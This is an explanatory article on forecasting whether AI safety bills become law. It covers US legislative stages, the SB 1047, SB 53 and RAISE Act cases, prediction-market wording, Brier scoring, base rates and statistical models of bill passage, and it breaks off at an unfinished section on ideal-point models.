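# Forecasting whether AI safety bills pass

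## How a bill becomes law and what a forecast has to predict

Legislative forecasting means estimating the probability that a member will vote a certain way, that a chamber will pass a bill, or that a bill will become law. Political scientists have modelled votes in the US Congress for decades. Prediction markets now also offer continuously updated odds on individual bills. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a contract serves as a rough probability. AI safety bills are a recent subject for both, and there are few past cases to learn from.

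An AI safety bill is one whose main purpose is to make developers of advanced AI test for, reduce or report serious risks. Most trackers count the much broader category of "AI bills". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) counts ten AI-related laws that New York enacted in 2025. Only one plainly fits the narrower definition; the others deal with matters such as companion chatbots and synthetic performers in advertisements. It is therefore a mistake to use the success rate of AI bills in general as the success rate for AI safety bills.

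Four measures come up again and again:

- California's SB 1047 (2024), by state senator Scott Wiener, would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations and $100 million in training costs in the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- California's SB 53 (2025), Wiener's milder successor bill, makes large developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and Newsom signed it.
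- New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite much of it.
- The proposed federal moratorium would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, a case of preemption (a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject), and the Senate struck it from a budget bill in July 2025.

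The moratorium is no safety bill itself, but a state safety law is worth little if Congress overrides it.

### From introduction to signature

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the steps by which a federal bill becomes law and notes that many bills skip or reorder them. Only a member can introduce a bill. The chamber gives it a number and sends it to the committee that handles its subject, which most bills never leave. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair picks the few that go forward. Committees and leaders can stop a bill by never scheduling a vote on it, a power political scientists call gatekeeping.

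If the chair picks the bill, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting where members vote on changes and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the bill, so a forecaster who sees one scheduled can infer that someone has already checked that the bill has enough votes.

A bill that clears committee joins a list of bills eligible for a floor vote, in which the whole chamber votes. Many never get one, and in the House the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills do. They can bring a bill up under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority for passage. Or they can have the Rules Committee write special terms for the bill, which then needs only a simple majority. A bill with 60% support would therefore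 pass only under the Rules Committee's terms.

The Senate has no rule that lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so a minority can block one by continuing the debate or threatening to. This is called a filibuster, and the Senate can overcome it through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two days of session later, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must agree. Because the threshold includes senators who are absent, a missing supporter hurts a bill as much as an opponent does. After cloture, the Senate can spend up to 30 more hours on the bill and then decides by simple majority. Opponents can filibuster most bills twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. The pivotal legislator, the member whose vote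 completes the majority a bill needs, is therefore usually the sixtieth senator rather than the fifty-first.

From January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 seats, so a bill with every Democrat behind it will still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. A simple majority can in effect override the 60-vote rule, but *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) described a party divided over whether to do so. Any forecast for a federal AI bill in 2027 therefore includes a guess, deliberate or not, about whether the rule will survive. Some budget measures are exempt from the rule under a procedure called budget reconciliation, which helps explain why supporters of the moratorium put it in a budget bill.

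Both chambers must then agree to the same text. In most cases the second chamber accepts what the first one passed. Otherwise the two send amended versions back and forth, or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise that each chamber must accept or reject without changes. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the result. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, except in some cases when Congress has adjourned. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but rarely does. This must all happen within the two-year Congress in which the bill was introduced. Otherwise the bill lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it under a new number.

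The number of stages a bill must clear matters more than any single stage. Suppose a bill has an 80% chance of clearing each of six stages once it gets there: committee and floor in one chamber, committee and floor in the other, agreement on a single text, and signature. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A forecaster who sees that the next stage is likely to succeed can easily become too confident that the bill will become law.

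State legislatures follow the same basic steps on their own calendars. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, the California Senate passed it on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August, and the governor returned it to the Senate with a veto on 29 September. The governor's decision takes longer in New York, where legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it.

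Much of this does not apply in countries such as the United Kingdom or Canada when the government has a parliamentary majority. Ministers there sit in parliament, control most of its timetable and can usually count on their own party's votes. Government bills nearly always become law, while bills from ordinary members rarely do without the government's support, and there is no presidential veto to predict. The uncertainty is about what happens before that, including whether ministers will introduce a bill at all and what they will concede during its passage. Minority and coalition governments fall in between. Methods that rely on roll calls, which record each legislator's vote by name, are less useful in such systems because party discipline leaves little variation to explain.

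### Four questions that sound like one

Somebody who asks whether a bill "will pass" may want to know any of four things:

1. How will a particular member vote?
2. Will a scheduled vote succeed?
3. Will the bill become law by a certain date?
4. Will its substance become law in any form?

A forecaster following the federal moratorium would have needed three different estimates of Senator Marsha Blackburn's position. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Tennessee Republican opposed the moratorium, then agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a version that would last five years instead of ten. After the deal collapsed, she helped offer the amendment that removed the moratorium.

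The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium. A "yes" was a vote against it, which anyone coding votes by machine could misread. The Markup (2025) reported that only a handful of Republicans had rebelled, which was enough because the party's majority was slim and Democrats were united. Nearly all the other Republicans joined them in the final vote, so a forecaster could have predicted the outcome correctly but been wrong about how most Republican senators would vote.

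The budget bill then became law without the moratorium, so a forecast that the bill would pass was correct even though preemption failed. The vote did not settle the preemption issue. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard, and a House bill with a preemption clause followed in July.

Conversely, a bill can fail while part of its substance survives in a later bill. SB 1047 never became law, but Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described SB 53 as a watered-down version of it.

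Whether the RAISE Act counts as having passed depends on whether a forecast tracks the bill's number or its contents. By number, it clearly passed, since Hochul signed the bill that legislators had approved. But New York governors use "chapter amendments", a bargain in which the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one to change it. Hochul first proposed replacing the text with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). According to MultiState's comparison, the negotiated version dropped a ban on releasing any model that its developer judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The result is much weaker than the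 June 2025 text but modestly stronger than SB 53, and the sponsors called it a victory.

There are also three defensible dates for when the bill became law. Hochul signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

A bill's provisions can also become law as part of an unrelated bill, so a forecaster who tracks only the original bill number will miss their passage. New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots was part of a budget bill. In Congress, this usually happens through a must-pass bill, one that is nearly certain to be enacted, such as the annual defense authorization.

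### How the wording decides the answer

Two similar prediction markets on SB 1047 in 2024 had different rules. Manifold's play-money question, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* (2024), paid out only if SB 1047 became law "as a substantively similar bill". Its creator would accept smaller changes but would not count a bill so gutted that it did essentially nothing. A similar bill under another number would not count either, and the deadline would move if the session ran late. Polymarket's real-money question depended on whether SB 1047 became law by 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 30 September 2024. Its rules, reproduced by the data site Struct (2024), allowed for a veto override before that deadline but did not cover amendments or renumbering.

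Five possible histories of the bill show where the two part:

| What happens to SB 1047 | Manifold | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Light amendments, signature in September | Yes | Yes |
| Amendments that leave it doing nothing, signature in September | No | Yes, read literally |
| Its text becomes law under another bill's number | No | Probably no, but open to dispute |
| The session runs late and it becomes law in October | Yes | No |
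| Veto, then a milder bill the next year | No | No |

The last row is roughly what happened, so both questions resolved the same way without dispute. If Newsom had demanded a rewrite as large as the RAISE Act's, Manifold's traders would have argued at length over the word "substantively". The cases in rows two to four are enough to create a gap between two market prices on nominally the same bill, even if traders agree about California politics.

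Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* (2024) would resolve yes only if the law included a "kill switch" for AI models. Traders disagreed about whether the bill had ever required developers to shut down copies outside their own control, and the question's creator ruled that without such a duty the answer would be no. A trader could therefore have forecast the politics correctly and still lost by misreading the bill. The original title also used "pass" where the description used "become law", and the creator corrected it after someone pointed out the difference. The distinction mattered because both chambers passed SB 1047 but it never became law.

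Broad questions can resolve differently from narrow ones. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* covered any new state law focused mainly on AI safety, whatever its bill number, and resolved yes.

Federal bills pose the same problem now. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 for developers of the largest models, originally barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline in November that would make this clause a minimum standard and let stricter state laws survive. This change would nearly reverse the bill's effect on those laws without changing its number. If Congress does not enact the bill before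 the current term ends in early January 2027, any successor will have a new number, and a question about "H.R. 9925" will resolve no even if the successor becomes law a few months later.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is one of two measures that help grade forecasts once the question is fixed. It measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, so nobody can check it on a single bill. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance will happen.

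The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, works for one forecast or for thousands. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and for a set of forecasts one takes the average. (Brier's original version adds up the errors on "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, so it pays to check which version a publication uses.)

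Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that he was roughly 75% confident SB 53 would be signed by the end of September 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September (New York Law Journal, 2025). Ball's Brier score is (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625, against 0.25 for someone who had said 50%. If Newsom had signed two days later, Ball would have scored 0.5625 with the same understanding of the bill, so one result is weak evidence about a forecaster.

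Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so shading a forecast up or down worsens the score on average. The second term is noise that no forecaster can remove, and it shrinks as q approaches zero. When few bills pass, even a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual bills can score well by giving each one a low probability.

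In an invented set of 100 bills, 4 become law. One forecaster gives every bill a 0% chance of becoming law, and another gives every bill 4%. A third picks out ten promising bills and gives each of them 30%, and gives each of the other ninety 1%. Three of the ten become law, as does one of the ninety. A fourth forecaster picks the same ten but gives each of them 90%.

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
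|---|---|---|
| 0% for every bill | 0.0400 | −4% |
| 4% for every bill | 0.0384 | 0 |
| 30% for ten bills, 1% for the rest | 0.0309 | 20% |
| 90% for the same ten, 1% for the rest | 0.0669 | −74% |

Always saying "no" scores 0.04, far better than the coin-flipper's 0.25, and is right about 96 bills in 100, but it is useless for telling which bills are more likely to pass. The third forecaster has real knowledge of which bills are promising, but she never puts any bill above 50%, so on a simple count of right and wrong calls she ties with the one who always says "no". The fourth knows just as much but scores worse than both constant forecasts because of overconfidence.

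The last column compares each score with that of the base rate, the share of comparable past bills that became law. This comparison is needed because calibration doesn't measure how well a forecaster can tell bills apart. If 4% of bills become law, a forecaster who gives every bill a 4% chance is perfectly calibrated. A model is worth running only if it scores better than that forecaster. In a fair test, the base rate comes from earlier years, since nobody knows the current year's share in advance.

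A forecasting model has to be compared with a baseline that suits the question. For newly introduced bills, the simplest baseline is to predict that every bill fails, but for scheduled floor votes it is to predict that every bill passes, because leaders avoid votes they expect to lose. A model that predicts 90% of floor votes correctly may therefore be no better than that baseline. Even a model that clearly beats it has been tested only on bills that someone had already decided to bring to a vote.

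## How often AI bills pass and which ones reach a vote

A forecaster who knows nothing about a bill should start from the base rate, which is low in Congress. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, studied 68,863 House and Senate bills from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (3.6%) became law.

Federal AI bills appear to do even worse. *From Proposals to Enactment* (Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, 2025) covers 150 of them from 2017 to 2025. Three had passed, or 2%, and none was about AI safety. Three successes are too few to show that Congress passes AI bills less often than other bills. If AI bills passed at the ordinary rate of 3.6%, a batch of 150 would still produce three laws or fewer about one time in five. The count also stopped in August 2025, when the newest bills had more than a year of their Congress left. The 150 are a narrow selection,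 since *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a count of 181 AI-related bills in Congress for 2023 alone.

Even if no AI safety bill has ever passed, the probability that one will pass isn't necessarily zero. When none of n comparable bills has passed, a standard rule of thumb is that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the passage rate is 3/n. With a hypothetical 30 past safety bills, the true rate could be anywhere from near zero to 10%.

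### State rates depend on who counts

State legislatures pass a larger share of AI bills than Congress does, but trackers disagree about how much larger. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* uses a very broad definition that takes in study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) took its figures from a Vanderbilt University database as it stood on 11 August 2025. FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. It also counts a bill as a success once both chambers have passed it, with or without a signature. All three describe the same year, 2025:

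| Source of the count | State AI bills | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | 12.0% |
| Vanderbilt database | 1,065 | 219 | 20.6% |
| FPF | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |

An AI safety bill puts duties on private developers, so the FPF figure is the closest match of the three. Using the 21% figure instead would roughly double a forecaster's starting estimate, only because it is based on a looser definition of an AI bill.

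The share of AI bills that states enact also changes from year to year. *Local US officials' views* counted 14 of 191 bills enacted in 2023, or 7%. MultiState counted 99 of 635 in 2024, or 16%. Some of that increase comes from switching trackers, which is a good reason to take the number of enacted bills and the total from the same tracker.

Even the passage rate for state bills on all subjects is uncertain. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) puts it above 30%, while MultiState puts it below 15%. The higher figure may include resolutions, many of which are ceremonial and pass easily.

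A bill's subject can shift the passage rate more than any of this. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, used a Brookings Institution tracker of 386 state bills, sorted into three themes. Bills on "responsible governance" had passed 38.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust, and bills protecting individuals had passed even less often. The 38.6% rate is almost certainly the wrong starting point for an AI safety bill, even though such a bill sounds like a governance bill. Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills pass because they are routine institution-building that few people oppose, a description that doesn't fit SB 1047.

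### Bills that are still pending

Another problem with the 38.6% pass rate for governance bills is that most of them were still active when the data ended on 20 October 2025. Of the 114 bills, 44 had passed, six had failed and 64 were still active. Among transparency bills, 80% were still active and fewer than 5% had failed. The two themes had similar failure rates, but a larger share of governance bills had finished.

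Reading 38.6% as the chance of passage treats all 64 pending bills as failures. If all of them eventually passed, the rate would be 95%. Leaving them out gives 88% (44 of the 50 finished bills), which is too high, because no legislature passes 88% of its governance bills. A bill's passage is recorded when it is signed, but most failed bills sit in committee until the session ends, so an early count includes most of the successes and few of the failures, a problem statisticians call censoring.

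The label "active" is doubtful. A companion piece, Denford, Dawson and colleagues' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), describes nearly the same data, 385 bills, as recording whether each had passed, been rejected or died by the end of the session. According to MultiState, 44 states were entering the second year of a two-year session in 2026. Unfinished bills carried over in 23 of them and died in the other 21. Some of the 64 bills listed as active in October therefore could no longer pass.

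The Consumer Federation of America made the opposite mistake in a September 2025 article, which treated the 846 AI bills in the Vanderbilt database that had not become law by August as dead. Newsom signed SB 53 eleven days after the article appeared, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. Unless the database omitted them, the 846 included both of these bills, which became the two most important AI safety laws in the country.

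The simplest remedy is to use only sessions that have ended. For a bill in a current session, the useful comparison is with bills that were still alive at the same point in earlier sessions. A bill still in its first committee three weeks before adjournment is much less likely to pass than when it was introduced, even though its listed status hasn't changed.

Denford and colleagues also looked for combinations of state characteristics shared by cases with the same outcome. One combination associated with bills not passing was high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate. California, New York and Illinois fit that description, yet they are the three states that have enacted frontier-safety laws. They introduce so many AI bills that many don't pass, which lowers their overall passage rate but is little help in predicting whether a particular bill will pass. Most bills in the data were also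 still pending, and the study counted them as not passed.

### The 2026 session and frontier-safety bills

Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites more than 800 state AI bills by 20 March 2026. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, later put the total above 1,500. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 at the same point in 2025 and 159 in all of that year. Dividing 109 by 1,500 (7%) does not give a base rate, because the two numbers come from different trackers and, as of 1 July, California had not enacted any of its AI bills for the year. It has since enacted several, according to the trade association CCIA (2026).

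But fewer states had enacted an AI law by July 2026, 29 compared with 39 a year earlier. Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure on state AI laws may explain some of the decline, but found no simple pattern by party or by how much federal broadband money a state stood to lose. The decline weakens the case for applying a 2025 passage rate to a 2026 bill, particularly in a state that has never passed an AI law.

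Bills on some AI topics pass much more easily than bills on others. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, out of more than 100 bills, and the 14 states were split between Democratic and Republican control. Frontier-safety bills have not passed as widely. Babwah Brennen found that a handful of states introduced bills like those of California and New York in 2026, and only Illinois was about to enact one. Its law, SB 315, adds yearly outside audits to the California and New York model. Connecticut adopted only protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, without requiring risk assessments, incident reports or audits.

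That makes three states with frontier-safety laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms. (The map caption in MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) lists New Jersey instead of Illinois, but New Jersey legislators were still considering their proposal in July.) The number of laws is therefore fairly certain, but the number of bills depends on whether a bill reintroduced the next year counts again and whether a bill with one frontier provision belongs in the set. The RAISE Act alone took two bills, the original and the one that rewrote it. Three laws would be a pass rate of 25% out of 12 bills, 15% out of 20, and 7.5% out of 40.

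A 5% to 20% chance of becoming law seems defensible for a frontier-safety bill just introduced in a state that Democrats control. The estimate should be lower in a Republican state, since none has passed such a law. The odds are much higher for bills that clear both chambers. SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all did, and three of the four became law.

### Who decides what gets a vote

Hardly any of these bills lose a vote. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin sorted their 150 federal bills by where they ended up. They found 89 stalled in committee, 26 with no action after introduction, 14 expired and 13 waiting on a calendar for a floor vote that had not come. Congress had voted on so few that the remaining categories are tiny: three bills passed and one "declined". (These numbers add up to 146. The other four bills are unaccounted for.)

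Gatekeeping works because a committee chair can block a bill just by not scheduling it. The chair doesn't have to win an argument about the bill, and no member has to cast a vote that an opponent could use in a campaign. Leaders also have a reason to hold back a bill that divides their own party, even if it would pass with votes from the other side. A bill that 60% of members would vote for can therefore have almost no chance of becoming law if the committee chair opposes it.

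Clearing one committee, or even two, may not be enough either. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) follows North Carolina's House Bill 934, an AI bill with enforcement provisions. The regulatory reform committee reported it favorably on 29 April 2025, and a judiciary committee did the same with a revised version a week later. The bill then went to the election law committee and stayed there.

The share of bills that reach the floor varies widely between states. Eidelman and colleagues found that 41% of bills reach the floor in an average state, compared with about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas and below 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts. New Jersey and Massachusetts both had major frontier AI or chatbot proposals before them in mid-2026, so a forecaster who assumed the national average for those states would have started with an estimate nearly three times too high. In the same data set, 23,000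 of 172,000 bills in Congress, or 13%, reached the floor.

### Models that predict which bills survive

A base rate is the same probability for every bill in a class. Several research groups have tried to improve on base rates by training statistical models on bills whose outcomes are known. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), an early example, predicted whether bills would get out of congressional committees. According to Nay, they found that using a bill's text improved the predictions, and he based his own list of variables on their sponsor and committee variables.

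His model uses three steps to predict whether a bill will become law. It first learns how enacted and failed bills use language, with a technique called word2vec that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to surround it. For a new bill, the model then calculates how well each sentence fits the language of each group, combines this with the base rate to get a probability, and averages over all the sentences. Finally, several machine-learning methods combine the text score with facts about the bill's context, including the sponsor's party, years in Congress and seat on the committee, the number of cosponsors, the subject and the month of introduction.

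Nay trained the model on past Congresses, predicted every bill in the next one, and repeated this for seven successive Congresses. The baseline gave each bill the past enactment rate of its chamber and had a Brier score of 0.035. At introduction, the full model scored 0.029, an improvement of 17%. Context alone scored 0.031, and text alone did no better than the baseline. A version that read only the titles scored 0.047, considerably worse than the baseline, which is a reason not to judge an AI safety bill's chances by its title alone.

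Using each bill's latest text and cosponsor count, the full model improved to 0.021, or 40% better than the baseline. For 87% of bills, the latest text is the original text because the bill never moved. A bill with a newer version has usually cleared some stage already, and the model can pick that up from the wording. The 40% improvement therefore partly reflects progress that bills had already made. For a newly introduced bill, the 17% figure is more relevant.

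Eidelman and colleagues at the data company FiscalNote studied whether bills reach the floor, an earlier and more common hurdle. They collected about a million bills from all 50 states and the District of Columbia and built separate models for each chamber. They counted a bill as a success if it had a recorded floor vote or passed its first chamber. The models used information available at or soon after introduction: the bill's sponsors, how effective those sponsors had been, which committee had the bill, how often that committee let bills through, and the words in the title and official description.

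Their baseline guesses the more common outcome in each state ("fails" in some, "reaches the floor" in others) and was right 68% of the time. The full model was right 85.9% of the time. A model using only the text was right 73.2% of the time, and one using only sponsors 75.9%. One using committee and basic bill information, without text or sponsors, reached 81%. Where a bill is sent seems to matter more than the wording of its title. Adding later events, such as amendments and committee votes, raised accuracy to 94%, for much the same reason that Nay's model improved.

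| Model | Outcome predicted | Baseline | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nay, at introduction | Federal bill becomes law | Brier 0.035 | Brier 0.029 |
| Nay, latest version | Federal bill becomes law | Brier 0.035 | Brier 0.021 |
| Eidelman and colleagues, at introduction | State bill reaches the floor | 68% correct | 85.9% correct |
| Eidelman and colleagues, with later events | State bill reaches the floor | 68% correct | 94% correct |

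The state results look better, but the test was easier. Eidelman and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other nine. Unless the data is split by date, the model can learn from bills introduced in the same session as the one it is predicting, or from later bills, which a real forecaster would not have. The probability of the outcome they predicted is also closer to 50% than the probability of enactment is, which leaves more room to beat the baseline.

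The features that matter most in the models differ from state to state. Bipartisan sponsorship was among the five most important sponsor features in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi but ranked below 200th in Minnesota, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Having sponsors on the committee mattered a great deal in New York and Illinois. A rule drawn from one state, such as "bipartisan bills do better," is therefore unreliable in another.

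### Two gates for AI bills

These models cover legislation in general. The nearest equivalent for AI is *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (Khan, Akengin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. The number of such bills per year grew more than 35-fold over that period, and most never reached a floor vote.

The study uses a two-stage hurdle model. One equation estimates the chance that a bill gets a floor vote, and another, fitted to the bills that got one, estimates the chance of enactment. The probability that a bill becomes law is the product:

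P(law) = P(vote) × P(law, given a vote)

Separating the stages matters because the same fact can improve a bill's chances at one stage and make no difference at the other. A single equation would average the two effects and might show no effect.

Khan and colleagues identify referral to a specialist committee as the main barrier to a floor vote, and cross-party alignment as the decisive factor in enactment. They also find that states enact AI bills at eight times the federal rate. Eight times the 2% from the 2025 data set would be 16%, which agrees with Virginia Commonwealth University's count of 142 laws from nearly 900 state AI bills in 2019 to 2024.

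The committee finding needs care because legislatures don't assign bills at random. An ambitious bill on frontier models is more likely to go to a technology committee than a bill creating a task force is, and it might have failed in any committee. The finding is also in tension with the 2025 study, which shares three authors with this one and recommends creating dedicated AI committees so that fewer bills get stuck. If referral to a specialist committee is the barrier, creating more of them could stop more bills. However, *Regulating AI* (2026) cites research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. The two findings can both be right, because those committees are often bodies that study AI and publish recommendations, building expertise before there is a bill, rather than standing committees that a bill has to get through.

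The finding on cross-party alignment is more intuitive, but it is easy to overread. Babwah Brennen found that only 31% of the AI laws enacted in early 2026 had sponsors from both parties, and 32% in 2025. That doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues, because their finding depends on how these laws compare with the bills that failed. If only 10% of failed bills had sponsors from both parties, 31% would be a strong signal. But a forecaster shouldn't dismiss a one-party bill in a state where that party controls the legislature and the governorship, since all three frontier-safety laws came from such states.

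Soon after a bill is introduced, its committee assignment probably deserves most of a forecaster's attention. Bipartisan support becomes more informative once leaders have scheduled a vote.

### Do more sponsors hurt?

In their 2025 study of federal bills, Khan and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which bills stall. The twelve predictors were eight topics, the chamber, the sponsor's party, whether the bill was bipartisan and the number of sponsors. Only the number of sponsors was statistically significant (coefficient 0.8068, p = 0.027). Surprisingly, bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. The researchers suggest that broad coalitions lead to more debate, which slows a bill down.

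A forecaster who believed this would mark a bill down every time a new member signed on. There are good reasons not to.

The p-value for sponsors is the chance of a result at least this strong if sponsors had no effect. When twelve predictors are tested at the usual 5% level, there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Khan and colleagues say they assessed significance after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1. With twelve tests, any original value above 0.083 would become exactly 1. Several of the values they list are above 0.5 but none is 1, so they look uncorrected. If so, the corrected value for sponsors is about 0.32, and the study has no significant results.

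The outcome is also a problem. Only four bills reached a final decision and only three passed, too few for a model with twelve predictors to identify what makes a bill succeed. The regression mostly compares one kind of failure with another. If "stalled" means the same there as in the tally of outcomes, the 89 stalled bills are being compared with a group made up largely of bills that had expired, sat on a calendar or seen no action. More sponsors might help a bill reach a committee before it dies, but this small success would appear in the model as harm.

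Evidence from a much larger sample points the other way. In Nay's model, trained on tens of thousands of bills, more cosponsors were associated with a higher probability of enactment, though this doesn't settle how much weight a cosponsor deserves.

The study's headline rate also doesn't match its bill counts. Khan and colleagues define the "action rate" as passed plus declined bills divided by all bills, and report 4.23% for AI bills and 6.25% for bills in general. But the tally for AI bills is four out of 150, or 2.7%. Three out of 71 or six out of 142 would give 4.23%, but neither matches the tally. The figure may be an average of yearly rates. Until someone explains it, the raw count of three in 150 is the one to use.

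### Laws inside other laws

All these figures track bills by number, but Congress enacts much of its legislation under another bill's number. Nay gives two examples. H.R. 3590 began as a short bill on housing taxes for members of the military and became the 906-page Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform. H.R. 34 began as a bill of about 30 pages on tsunami warnings and became the 312-page 21st Century Cures Act. Nay's model gave H.R. 3590 a 23% chance of enactment based on its original text, so the estimate was for the housing tax bill rather than the health reform.

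A data set built on bill numbers wrongly records the tsunami bill as a success for tsunami policy, and wrongly records earlier bills as failures if their provisions ended up in the final law. Nay, citing Yano and colleagues, notes that tax bills are especially likely to "fail" because Congress has folded them into other legislation. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson looked for bills that became law as parts of other bills, which they call hitchhikers. They found that more Senate bills became law as parts of House bills than by passing on their own.

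Legislators attach other provisions to must-pass bills because leaders have to bring those bills to the floor. A provision in the annual defense authorization, for example, reaches the floor without its own slot on the calendar or a separate 60-vote hurdle in the Senate. Someone still has to agree to include a provision in a must-pass bill, and the chambers can remove it before final passage, as the Senate did with the state AI moratorium.

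Finding hitchhikers, the provisions of failed bills that pass inside other laws, takes more work than looking up a bill's status. Researchers can break each failed bill into sections, search enacted laws for matching text, and read the matches to weed out boilerplate. This method misses reworded provisions. Researchers must also decide how to treat partial matches, such as Connecticut's whistleblower clause, which is one provision of a frontier-safety law, enacted without the rest. A forecaster who wants to know whether a bill's substance will become law needs a separate estimate of the chance that it passes inside another law, and none of the AI base rates above includes one.

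### Multiplying the stages

A forecast for an imaginary frontier-safety bill in a state under Democratic control combines four estimates. The first is a 30% chance of reaching the floor, a guess that starts from the 41% average for all state bills and is lowered because most AI bills never get there. Once the bill gets a vote, it has a 95% chance of passing, because leaders rarely schedule votes they expect to lose. The 55% chance of passing the second chamber is another guess. The 75% chance of being signed is based on a tiny sample, the four frontier-safety bills that reached a governor.

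| Stage | Chance of clearing it | Chance of becoming law just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a floor vote in the first chamber | 30% | 12% |
| Winning that vote | 95% | 39% |
| Passing the second chamber | 55% | 41% |
| Signature | 75% | 75% |

Each number in the last column is the product of the probabilities of clearing the remaining stages. The 12% at the top matches MultiState's rate for 2025, but this supports the estimates only weakly, because two of the probabilities are guesses that could be adjusted to produce a match.

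The table shows where more research would help. Being certain that the bill would win its first floor vote, instead of 95% sure, would raise the overall estimate by only 0.6 percentage points. Learning that the committee chair supports the bill, which would raise the first stage from 30% to 45%, would add about six points. Learning that a vote is on the calendar would more than triple the estimate.

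A bill that fails on its own can still become law as part of another bill. Suppose that happens to 3% of the bills that fail. The state estimate would rise from 12% to 14%, and the estimate for a federal AI bill would rise from 2% to about 5%. In Congress, an AI bill could therefore be more likely to become law inside another bill than on its own.

When a forecast multiplies the chances of clearing each stage, the easiest mistake is to use the chance for bills in general rather than for bills that have cleared the previous stages. The two can be very different. For example, if half of all bills have leadership support and clear each of four stages 90% of the time, and the other half lack it and clear each stage 30% of the time, the average chance per stage is 60%. Using 60% for all four stages gives a 13% chance of passing. But most bills that clear the first stage have leadership support,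 so the chance rises to 75% at the second stage, 84% at the third and 88% at the fourth. Multiplying these by the 60% for the first stage gives the correct answer, 33%.

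## Estimating votes from past roll calls with ideal-point models

Once leaders schedule a vote, a forecaster has to estimate how each member will vote. Political scientists usually start with an ideal-point model, which uses past roll calls to assign each legislator a position, called an ideal point, on a scale. In the US Congress, the scale usually runs from liberal to conservative, even though the model uses only members' yes and no votes and has no information about party or ideology.

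### From two outcomes to a probability

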